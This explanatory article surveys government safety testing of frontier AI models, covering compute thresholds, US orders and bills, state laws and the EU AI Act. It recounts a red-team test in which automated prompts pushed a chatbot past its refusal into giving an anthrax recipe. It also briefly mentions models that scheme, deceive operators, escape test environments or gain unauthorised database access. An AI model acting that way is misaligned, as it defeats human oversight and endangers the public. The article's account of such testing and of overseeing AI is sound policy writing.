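# Government safety testing of highly capable AI models, and how to set the threshold that triggers it

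## What a government testing mandate is

A government testing mandate for artificial intelligence (AI) is a legal rule that requires developers of the most capable AI models to test them for dangerous abilities, or to let others test them, usually before release. Such rules target a handful of companies and focus on severe harms: help with biological or chemical weapons, help with breaking into computer systems, and loss of human control over an AI system. The United States had no federal mandate in July 2026. That month, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, set out the choice between continuing voluntary cooperation and requiring tests before release. Some US states and foreign governments already place duties on developers.

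The models in question are frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes them as the most capable members of a larger class called foundation models, which take a great deal of data and computing power to produce and can then serve many different uses. Models stop qualifying as newer ones overtake them, as has happened to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, two of the report's examples from March 2025. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) therefore defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed figure for size or computing power, and treats the boundary as shifting with technical progress and with the tools and permissions that people give a model. This definition is workable for researchers, but legislators look for a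 number because companies need to know whether a law applies to them.

Governments most often base the threshold on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten, such as 10^26, which is a one followed by 26 zeros. Training compute is convenient for a rule because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, but it is only loosely related to what the model can do.

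An evaluation is a structured test of a model's abilities or behaviour. One common kind is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Some evaluations measure dangerous abilities, while others test safeguards, such as refusals, filters and account checks, which stop users from getting dangerous help. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test of safeguards at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests AI models. Four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients needed to make anthrax, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe.

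The model had been able to produce the recipe all along but had refused to. A tester who stopped at the refusal would have learned something about the safeguards, but not how dangerous the model would be if they failed. Developers therefore often give government testers a version of the model with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Testing done before customers or the public can use the model is called pre-deployment testing.

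### Four duties that are easy to confuse

"Testing", "vetting" and "oversight" can each refer to rules that require very different things of a company. To see the differences, suppose a company called Tarn has just trained a model called Heron, using 4 × 10^26 operations, and wants to release it in six weeks. Tarn's staff have noticed that Heron can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them.

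A duty to publish a safety plan requires Tarn to explain publicly how it deals with dangerous abilities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such a plan a frontier AI safety framework and says it typically consists of if-then commitments, under which the company takes certain measures if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Tarn might promise that if a model can break into a well-defended company network unaided, only customers whose identity Tarn has checked can use it. Outsiders can then hold Tarn to that promise. But Tarn chose the level itself, and a plan it wrote a year ago contains nothing about Heron.

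A duty to report test results goes further, because Tarn must tell the government what its staff found. Officials learn that Heron is good at finding software flaws, which the safety plan would not have revealed. But they still rely on Tarn's account of tests that Tarn designed and ran, and a careless test that finds nothing would still reassure them. The British government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) complained that companies ran most evaluations of the most advanced models internally, and that nobody outside, including governments, could verify the results.

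If the law instead requires Tarn to submit to outside tests, Tarn must give working access to Heron to people it does not control, either government staff or private assessors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a demanding version, in which third parties use deep, secure access to non-public information to evaluate a developer's systems and practices and verify its safety claims. For Tarn, that could mean supplying a copy of Heron with its refusals removed, opening internal records and having engineers answer questions, all within the six weeks. The testers may well conclude that Heron is very good at hacking, but Tarn can still release it on the planned date unless another rule forbids it.

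An approval rule, also called preclearance, goes further by barring Tarn from releasing Heron until the government agrees. If the agency is short of staff and has not finished after six weeks, Heron waits, whereas under a testing duty with a fixed window Tarn could release it once the window closed. Medicines are the familiar comparison, since a drug company needs a regulator's permission before it can sell a new one. Crash testing is closer to the duty to submit to outside tests. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes how US government researchers run cars into walls, analyse the results and share them with the public. The same agency also sets national safety standards, however, and nothing comparable exists for AI models.

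A government testing mandate would take away developers' freedom to decline testing. Outside testing of frontier models is already an established practice in the United States. By May 2026 the US testing body had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, under voluntary agreements with developers.

### From threshold to consequence

A rule that reaches as far as outside tests needs several parts to work in sequence, and Heron can be followed through them.

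A testing mandate begins with a coverage threshold, which decides which models or companies the rule applies to. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 training operations. Heron exceeds it, and Tarn could have calculated that before training ended. Bommasani and colleagues call such thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", mention the number of users as another possible measure, and advise policymakers to keep the power to change both the measure and the figure. A legislator could also base the threshold on capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines the frontier that way, on the ground that capabilities relate more directly to risk than computing power or spending does. But somebody would then have to test Heron to find out whether the mandate requires testing it, a problem that a compute threshold avoids, though it is a crude measure.

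Once the rule covers Heron, the testers need more than an ordinary chat window, where the model would mostly refuse their requests. A version without safeguards lets them measure the underlying ability, and Tarn's records would let them check how the company ran its own tests. Even a leading institute like AISI cannot count on good access. The Star reports that its researchers receive no information about how developers train and build the top models.

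Then come the tests. Say the testers set Heron ten simulated break-ins, and it completes seven.

The coverage threshold determined whether Heron would be tested. Someone now has to judge the result against a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers further duties. A score of seven out of ten means little without knowing what attackers can already do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term marginal risk for the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Heron adds little to what attackers can do if anyone can download a free model that completes six of the same ten break-ins, but it adds a great deal if the next best model completes only one.

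The last part is a legal consequence. The law might require Tarn to strengthen Heron's safeguards, sell it only to vetted customers or hold it back, or it might require nothing. Britain's testing arrangement lacks this part. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology stated at the outset that the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe" and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. A British finding about Heron would inform Tarn, but Tarn would decide how to respond. Such findings can still change what a company does. Xander Davies, who leads a red team at AISI, told the reporters that developers try to fix the problems his team finds and report back.

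### The two institutes and the 2023 order

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced AISI in November 2023 at an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It has roughly 100 staff, drawn from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million in government funding. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when it took its present name, according to Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*.

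Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department. The department announced it as the U.S. AI Safety Institute in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), in the same week as the British institute. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. In November 2026, ABC News reported that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

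The American institute grew out of an executive order that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Leading US companies had made voluntary promises on AI safety that July, and the order added compulsory reporting under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies developing a "dual-use foundation model" had to tell the government about their training runs, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of their red-team tests. The definition in the Federal Register (2023) was based on ability, and covered models that showed, or could easily be modified to show, high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security, even if they had safeguards. One of its three examples was hacking, described as the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws.

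Ability was hard to apply as a working test, however, and the order told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions. Until the department did so, the order used compute thresholds. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report. Running at full theoretical speed, a cluster at that threshold would reach the general model threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or a little under twelve days.

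Of the four duties, this was reporting. The order's reporting section gave officials no right to run their own tests on a company's model and no power to hold one back. The administration's language was more ambitious. In January 2024, as the duty was about to take effect, the White House adviser Ben Buchanan said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies had to meet that bar. Companies had agreed on categories of test but did not yet have to follow a common standard (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*), so there was no set level that a model could pass or fail.

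On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, President Donald Trump revoked the order and its requirement to submit safety tests, which he had judged overly burdensome and hostile to innovation, as CIO Dive recounts. The institute survived, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists an assessment from that summer under the older name. The institute's 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI also continued, in revised form. After the order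 was revoked, federal testing rested on agreements like these.

### Why hacking ability came to the fore in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement. In the following weeks, the institute also reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours.

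On 4 May, news outlets reported that the Trump administration was considering preclearance of new models, and the next day CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* describes these moves as a sharp change from the earlier policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. On 2 June, Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine models with strong hacking ability before release. The Congressional Research Service classes the order as voluntary and short of licensing or preclearance.

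Hacking also gives governments a reason to test models before release. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, and both groups get it at the same time when it is released. Earlier access gives defenders time to find and fix some of the flaws first. How much time they need depends on how much the model adds to what attackers can already do.

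## Federal orders and bills in the United States

At the start of 2026, the federal government could test an unreleased model only if the developer agreed. The agreements that CAISI announced in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did not change this. They brought the number of developers with such agreements to at least five, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the agreements, CAISI's staff test the models that developers provide. Developers could legally decline to sign, and CAISI could not block a model's release, even if the test results alarmed its staff.

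By the first week of December, members of Congress had written three bills that would let the Commerce Department block a dangerous model, but Congress had passed none of them. The White House had kept to voluntary arrangements, although it was asking more of companies in December than it had in June.

### The order of 2 June

Section 3 of Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals with access to new models. Trump gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and to design a voluntary framework for the companies that make such models. The three are the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency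 (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks.

If staff at the imaginary company Tarn suspect that its model Heron is above the threshold, they have to ask, because the benchmark is secret. The director of the NSA decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other War Department officials. If Heron is covered, Tarn can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before passing it to "trusted partners". Tarn and the government choose those partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

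The head start is meant to support the defensive work in Section 2, which provides for a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where government and industry coordinate their searches for software flaws, confirm what they find and distribute repairs. CISA also has to help get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, to agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

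Obernolte and Trahan, the two House members behind that summer's main bill, described the arrangement as a 30-day review period in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But 30 days is a maximum, so a company that offered three would still be taking part. The period also ends when trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. With six weeks until release, Tarn could give officials access for 30 days and then its partners for the remaining 12.

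The order does not specify which tests officials should run during those days, or what happens if Heron does alarmingly well. The safeguards it lists mostly protect the company, and cover confidentiality, intellectual property, nondisclosure and leaks by insiders. The order gives CAISI no role of its own. The three departments must consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, when they build the system, but the order does not list Commerce among the officials the NSA consults before designating a model.

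Under the last provision of Section 3, nobody may read the section as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An agency therefore cannot claim that the June order gave it power to hold Heron back. Congress could still create such a requirement, and the same president or a later one could issue a different order based on a different statute.

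### A hidden framework and a signed accord

CBS News reported that officials finalised the voluntary framework in August, but that the White House had still not published it on 10 September. Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, because a developer who knew the tasks could prepare a model for them. The reason for also keeping secret the terms on which private companies cooperate is less clear. Outsiders could not tell how much time companies were expected to give, what version of a model officials would receive, or what a company had to do to leave.

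On 29 September Trump signed a separate accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. It contained safety promises but no dates, according to Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026). The White House task force on superintelligence, or SI Force, is responsible for the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. It adopted its charter in mid-October, Gold reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). On 3 December task force leaders and company executives set deadlines for four central goals of the accord, which remains nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

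Each company has until 31 December to form an internal team that monitors the safety of its models and to hire an outside auditor. By 31 January 2027 it must write standards for its internal controls and set up an independent committee to review whether it is keeping to the accord. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report on the meeting, adds that the parties had not yet fully defined the "key areas" that the controls are meant to monitor. The order of the deadlines is odd, because an auditor who starts on 31 December may have to wait a month for the standards to audit against.

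The accord goes further than the June order in one respect, since it brings in outsiders by a fixed date. But the company hires them, and Faisal notes that the company faces no penalty for missing the deadline. Coverage is also incomplete because Microsoft, which signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, is not among the six signatories.

These arrangements may not be fully voluntary in practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a comparison in the newsletter Transformer, says a Senate proposal to require approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (AiSeek, 2026), a thinly sourced news summary, says the administration made it compulsory on 9 October for all AI companies to report security incidents, with no penalties specified. If that account is right, companies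 must report incidents, but the rule does not require them to submit to tests.

### Early attempts in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the clearest testing mandate in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025, before the alarm about Mythos. The Department of Energy would have 90 days from enactment to set up a programme for testing advanced systems, and developers who refused to cooperate would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers whose systems exceed a compute threshold would have to take part and, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, submit those systems before putting them on the market.

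Hawley and Blumenthal wanted test results partly as evidence for a later law. Under the purposes section of the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), testing is meant to give Congress data on which to base decisions about regulation. The department would then send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The text on congress.wiki requires that plan to analyse what testing had revealed about, among other things, weapons potential, self-replication and scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, and to recommend standards, certification and licensing. The deadline is 360 days, and the options for dealing with superintelligence extend to nationalisation, as MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes with approval.

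This approach would let Congress use the first year of tests to help decide which results should count as too dangerous, instead of guessing today. But developers would face a heavy duty while the government was still working out what it wanted from them. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025 and had moved no further by June 2026.

Another Senate bill would have given the government access to a model for 45 days, compared with a maximum of 30 days in Trump's order. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, blocked it.

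### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican in the House, had spent months looking for a Democrat to back a bill overriding state AI laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, and wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking ability had motivated her, according to commentary by LawAI. On 4 June, two days after Trump signed his order, they released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Axios reported that day that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies (*What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026).

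On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with five cosponsors, including Trahan. It is H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and it went to committee. The bill's duties depend on the developer's size, with thresholds based on compute, revenue and spending. The main duties, according to the statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, are model cards (short public documents about a model), risk-management plans, independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments.

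The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a large developer to publish a safety plan and follow it. The plan must explain how the company decides whether a model has a dangerous capability, how it uses a third party to check that judgement, and how it reviews the results before releasing the model or using it internally. The company must also hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows the plan. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, although the company may pay for the audit.

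The largest developers are also checked by independent verification organisations, which are private assessors licensed by the government. These assessors review the company's plan, governance, monitoring and risk reduction. They must propose benchmarks and methods when they apply for a licence, so they may well test models. But the text requires them to judge whether the company manages catastrophic risk adequately, which it does if a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, given the likelihood and size of both. A tester can report that Heron completed seven of ten simulated break-ins. Deciding whether Heron's benefits outweigh a small chance of a billion-dollar attack is a different task, and an assessor would have much less evidence for it.

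Under this scheme, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the assessors, but government staff would not test models. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists three sets of rules due within 180 days of enactment. Developers would have a year from enactment to publish their plans and arrange the first audit. The July version also provided for emergency orders against models posing an imminent catastrophic risk and overrode state laws that impose new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to BillTrack50.

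Trahan later revised the bill without Obernolte, though she has said they are still talking. Her version keeps the private assessors and the power to block models but no longer overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three current proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

### The Senate and the bills of late 2026

In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) relays a Reuters report that senators were negotiating over an AI bill in September. The bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. It would also let Washington block unsafe models, and it would override state laws.

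Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a rival set of principles on 7 October. Under them, NIST would write safety standards for frontier models, the government and private groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that companies met the standards. An aide told Roll Call (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026) that checking whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon might call for national security expertise, while a private tester might know more about AI agents that deceive their operators or escape a test environment.

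Cantwell's framework had no bill text, and her staff had left the penalties to later negotiations, but it marked a change in her position. Earlier in the year she had cosponsored S. 3952, which would have given NIST's testing centre a statutory basis and required it to develop voluntary testing standards. Cruz has expressed interest in "independent judges" of AI safety, so the two senior members of the committee both see a role for outside assessors. He also wants a federal standard to address the patchwork of state laws.

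Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had called for legislation requiring independent monitors inside every AI company in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). His MONITOR Act, introduced around the start of December, goes much further. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would carry out the evaluations. Of the current bills, it is the closest to how governments regulate new medicines.

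The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act gives more of the testing to the government. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy emphasised bringing in "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work, and Jacobs promised civil penalties and a narrow emergency power to stop dangerous models.

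Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any deployment, including internal use. This would close a gap in the June order, where the 30 days apply only if a company plans to give the model to trusted partners. If Tarn kept Heron for its own engineers, the 30 days would not apply, although Heron could still do damage from inside Tarn's network. Models would also have to meet federal safety standards, and CAISI could require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow.

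Hashim and colleagues, who favour strong rules, consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three, though they see its delayed start as its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if the president signed the bill on the first day of the new Congress in January 2027, routine testing would not begin until about July 2028.

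| Instrument | What developers must do | Who tests or assesses | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Give access, if they have signed | CAISI | Operating; voluntary |
| June order | Nothing; they may offer up to 30 days' access | NSA decides which models are covered | In force; voluntary |
| September accord | Form a safety team and hire an auditor by 31 December | Auditors that the companies hire | Signed; nonbinding |
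| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Submit models before sale | Department of Energy | No movement reported since September 2025 |
| Cantwell framework | Meet NIST standards and accept continuous testing | Government and private testers | Principles only |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Publish a safety plan and have it audited; the largest also face assessments | Licensed private assessors | In House committee |
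| FRONTIER Act, revised | Undergo evaluation overseen by Commerce | Private assessors | Trahan's revision, without Obernolte |
| MONITOR Act | Get approval before release | Private assessors | Newly introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Admit evaluators and meet federal standards | Government staff | Discussion draft |

All of these bills have little time left to pass. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then expires. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in a Congress that Democrats control, quite possibly with Cantwell chairing the Commerce Committee.

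### What the companies proposed

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked Congress to impose legal duties on AI companies. Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework in June and later turned it into a draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine companies and their models. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

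Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also override some state laws. The draft infuriated safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

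In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI proposes a federal framework. Its main elements are evaluations for severe risks, transparency reports that outsiders can compare across companies, third-party audits, and requirements that developers would have to meet before selling to the government. The sales requirements would give companies a commercial reason to comply, but they would matter little to a developer that did not want federal customers.

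The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint reads as a list of duties, although the duties have to be carried out in sequence and the most important ones depend on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. The same problem affects much of what Congress has proposed. If a statute requires an audit before anyone has agreed how to conduct one, nobody will know how much to rely on the auditor's report.

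### Voluntary or compulsory

The simplest argument for voluntary testing is that a president can start it without Congress. An executive order directs federal agencies. It can impose a new duty on a private company only by drawing on a power that Congress has already granted, as Biden did when he used the Defense Production Act to demand reports. No federal law yet gives an agency a general power to enter an AI company and test an unreleased model. The Commerce Department created CAISI and has already changed the center's name and priorities. Trump could therefore invite companies to cooperate in June, but compelling them would have required a broad reading of an old statute and probably led to lawsuits.

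Voluntary arrangements have also moved faster. Officials finished the framework within about three months of the June order, and the companies have 93 days from signing the accord to hire auditors. The FRONTIER Act allows a year before the first audits, and most of SAFE AI's provisions would not apply for 18 months. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill allowed only 90 days to set up a programme, but a department that has to recruit testers and build secure facilities might well miss that deadline. The voluntary route is plainly the better way to get some testing done in 2026, but it may not be in 2028, when a law passed now would be in operation.

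Supporters of the White House approach also worry about China. Trump's order ties AI to "global AI dominance" and rejects regulation that might slow American companies. Supporters argue that if Heron has to wait for a government tester, a Chinese rival that doesn't have to wait can catch up or take Tarn's customers. The strength of this argument depends on the length of the delay. An open-ended approval process could delay Tarn's release by months. A fixed 30-day period would delay it less, and perhaps not at all if officials worked while Tarn was still preparing the release.

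Another problem with this argument is that Trump has already invited every company with a covered model to give the government up to 30 days. Making the same 30 days compulsory would delay only the companies that would have refused, whose models the government would otherwise not see. A federal law might also apply to Chinese companies. The July FRONTIER text covers models available or used in "interstate or foreign commerce", which on its face includes a Chinese model sold to American customers, although enforcing the duty against a company in Beijing could be difficult.

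The main argument for making testing mandatory is that companies can refuse a voluntary test. If Tarn gives officials the full 30 days and a competitor with an equally capable model gives none, the competitor can release a month earlier, and Tarn has a reason to refuse next time. Schiff wants a requirement that covers all companies, which would remove this disadvantage. It would also stop a company from withdrawing when a test threatened an important launch, which is when the government would most want to see the results.

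So far, the leading developers have mostly chosen to take part. At least five have had agreements with CAISI, and six signed the accord. But they signed while Congress was drafting bills to compel them, and they may have cooperated partly to avoid stricter requirements. Their record is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if the threat of legislation went away.

Informal pressure also creates a problem for the companies. If Hashim and colleagues are right that developers already need the administration's approval in practice, Tarn faces a requirement it cannot look up or easily challenge in court. A statute could set a deadline for the testers, require officials to give reasons and provide a right of appeal. The sponsors of SAFE AI promise due process alongside government oversight, and a developer waiting on an unexplained decision might welcome that.

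Congress could require safety testing without giving the government power to block a release, though much of the argument treats the two powers as one. It could require Tarn to provide access to Heron for 30 days and leave Tarn free to release the model on the thirty-first. That would address the problem of companies refusing testing or withdrawing from it, and would limit the delay that worries people who fear losing ground to China. The government would learn what Heron could do and could warn the hospitals and banks most exposed to it. All three December proposals would also let the Commerce Department block releases, so their supporters have to show that officials will be able to tell from a few weeks of testing which models to stop.

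## Rules in US states, the European Union, Britain and Asia

While Congress was still drafting bills, legislatures elsewhere placed binding duties on frontier developers. Suppose Tarn is a large American company that sells its AI model Heron around the world. It would have to publish safety documents in California, evaluate the model under European law and send a risk assessment to the South Korean government. These rules would not routinely subject Heron to government testing before its release. Britain has a government team that tests models before release, but no law requires developers to give it access.

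### Three American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers' duties under the law depend on the computing power behind a model and on the developer's revenue, and they apply wherever the company has its headquarters. As a large developer, Tarn has to publish a framework explaining how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk and how it protects the model from theft. The law sets the threshold for a catastrophe at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic's leaked draft bill used the same figures.

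When Tarn releases Heron, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

SB 53 requires Tarn to disclose its use of outside reviewers, but doesn't require it to use any. Tarn's framework has to describe its approach to using third parties, and the report on Heron has to state how far outside evaluators took part in the assessment, even if none did.

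The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a false statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to follow the published framework. But SB 53 gives officials no right to run the model, so to show that Tarn had misdescribed Heron, they would need to know what Tarn's staff had found. They would probably depend on an employee to tell them, which may be why the law protects whistleblowers.

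New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar, but it shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. It does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois had passed its own law by October 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

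*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, examines SB 53 a year after it passed. Its writers, who include several contributors to the 2025 California report, explain the law as a response to a dilemma. If legislators act early, they may lock in bad rules, but if they wait for better evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence about the results, which legislators can use later. Government bodies are supposed to check the companies' claims.

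So far California relies more on trusting AI companies than on verifying what they say. Ziosi and colleagues want the state to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to make sure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents. They also consider some basic questions unsettled, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary of incidents until 2027, so the public cannot yet tell how well reporting works. Meanwhile, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases during the year, which has made the risks easier to document.

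The Carnegie group helped to inspire the law and is sympathetic to it. One of its members now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, both of which have a stake in the law. The group's complaint that verification is weak carries more weight because praising the law would have been easier.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act goes further than the state laws by requiring developers to test their models. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". These models match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models and could therefore cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes a set threshold, and the European Commission can also designate models itself.

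Article 55 would require Tarn to evaluate Heron with up-to-date methods, including red-teaming, which the Act calls adversarial testing. Tarn would also have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Because Tarn is based outside the EU, it would have to appoint a representative there before putting Heron on the market. But Tarn's own staff could run the evaluations, and the Act does not require approval before release.

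The Commission published the details in a Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Most of the large Western developers signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and persuade the Commission by other means that it has done so.

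Under the safety chapter, Tarn would examine four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation of people. It would report its findings to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, normally by the day of release. It would also bring in independent evaluators, which SB 53 does not require. Tarn can skip outside evaluation if it can show that Heron is at least as safe as a comparable model already known to be safe, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception could be important because few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

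The Commission can also evaluate a model itself under Article 92 if a company's documents are not enough to judge whether the company complies, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The AI Office first consults a board of member states. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through its developer interface or by further technical means, including the source code.

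If the evaluation of Heron went badly, the Commission could require Tarn to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A company that refuses access or breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither the US federal government nor the British government has an equivalent power of inspection. But the Commission's power works more like an investigation than a routine check, because Article 92 does not make an evaluation a condition of release. Customers in Paris could be using Heron for months before the AI Office had reason to open a case.

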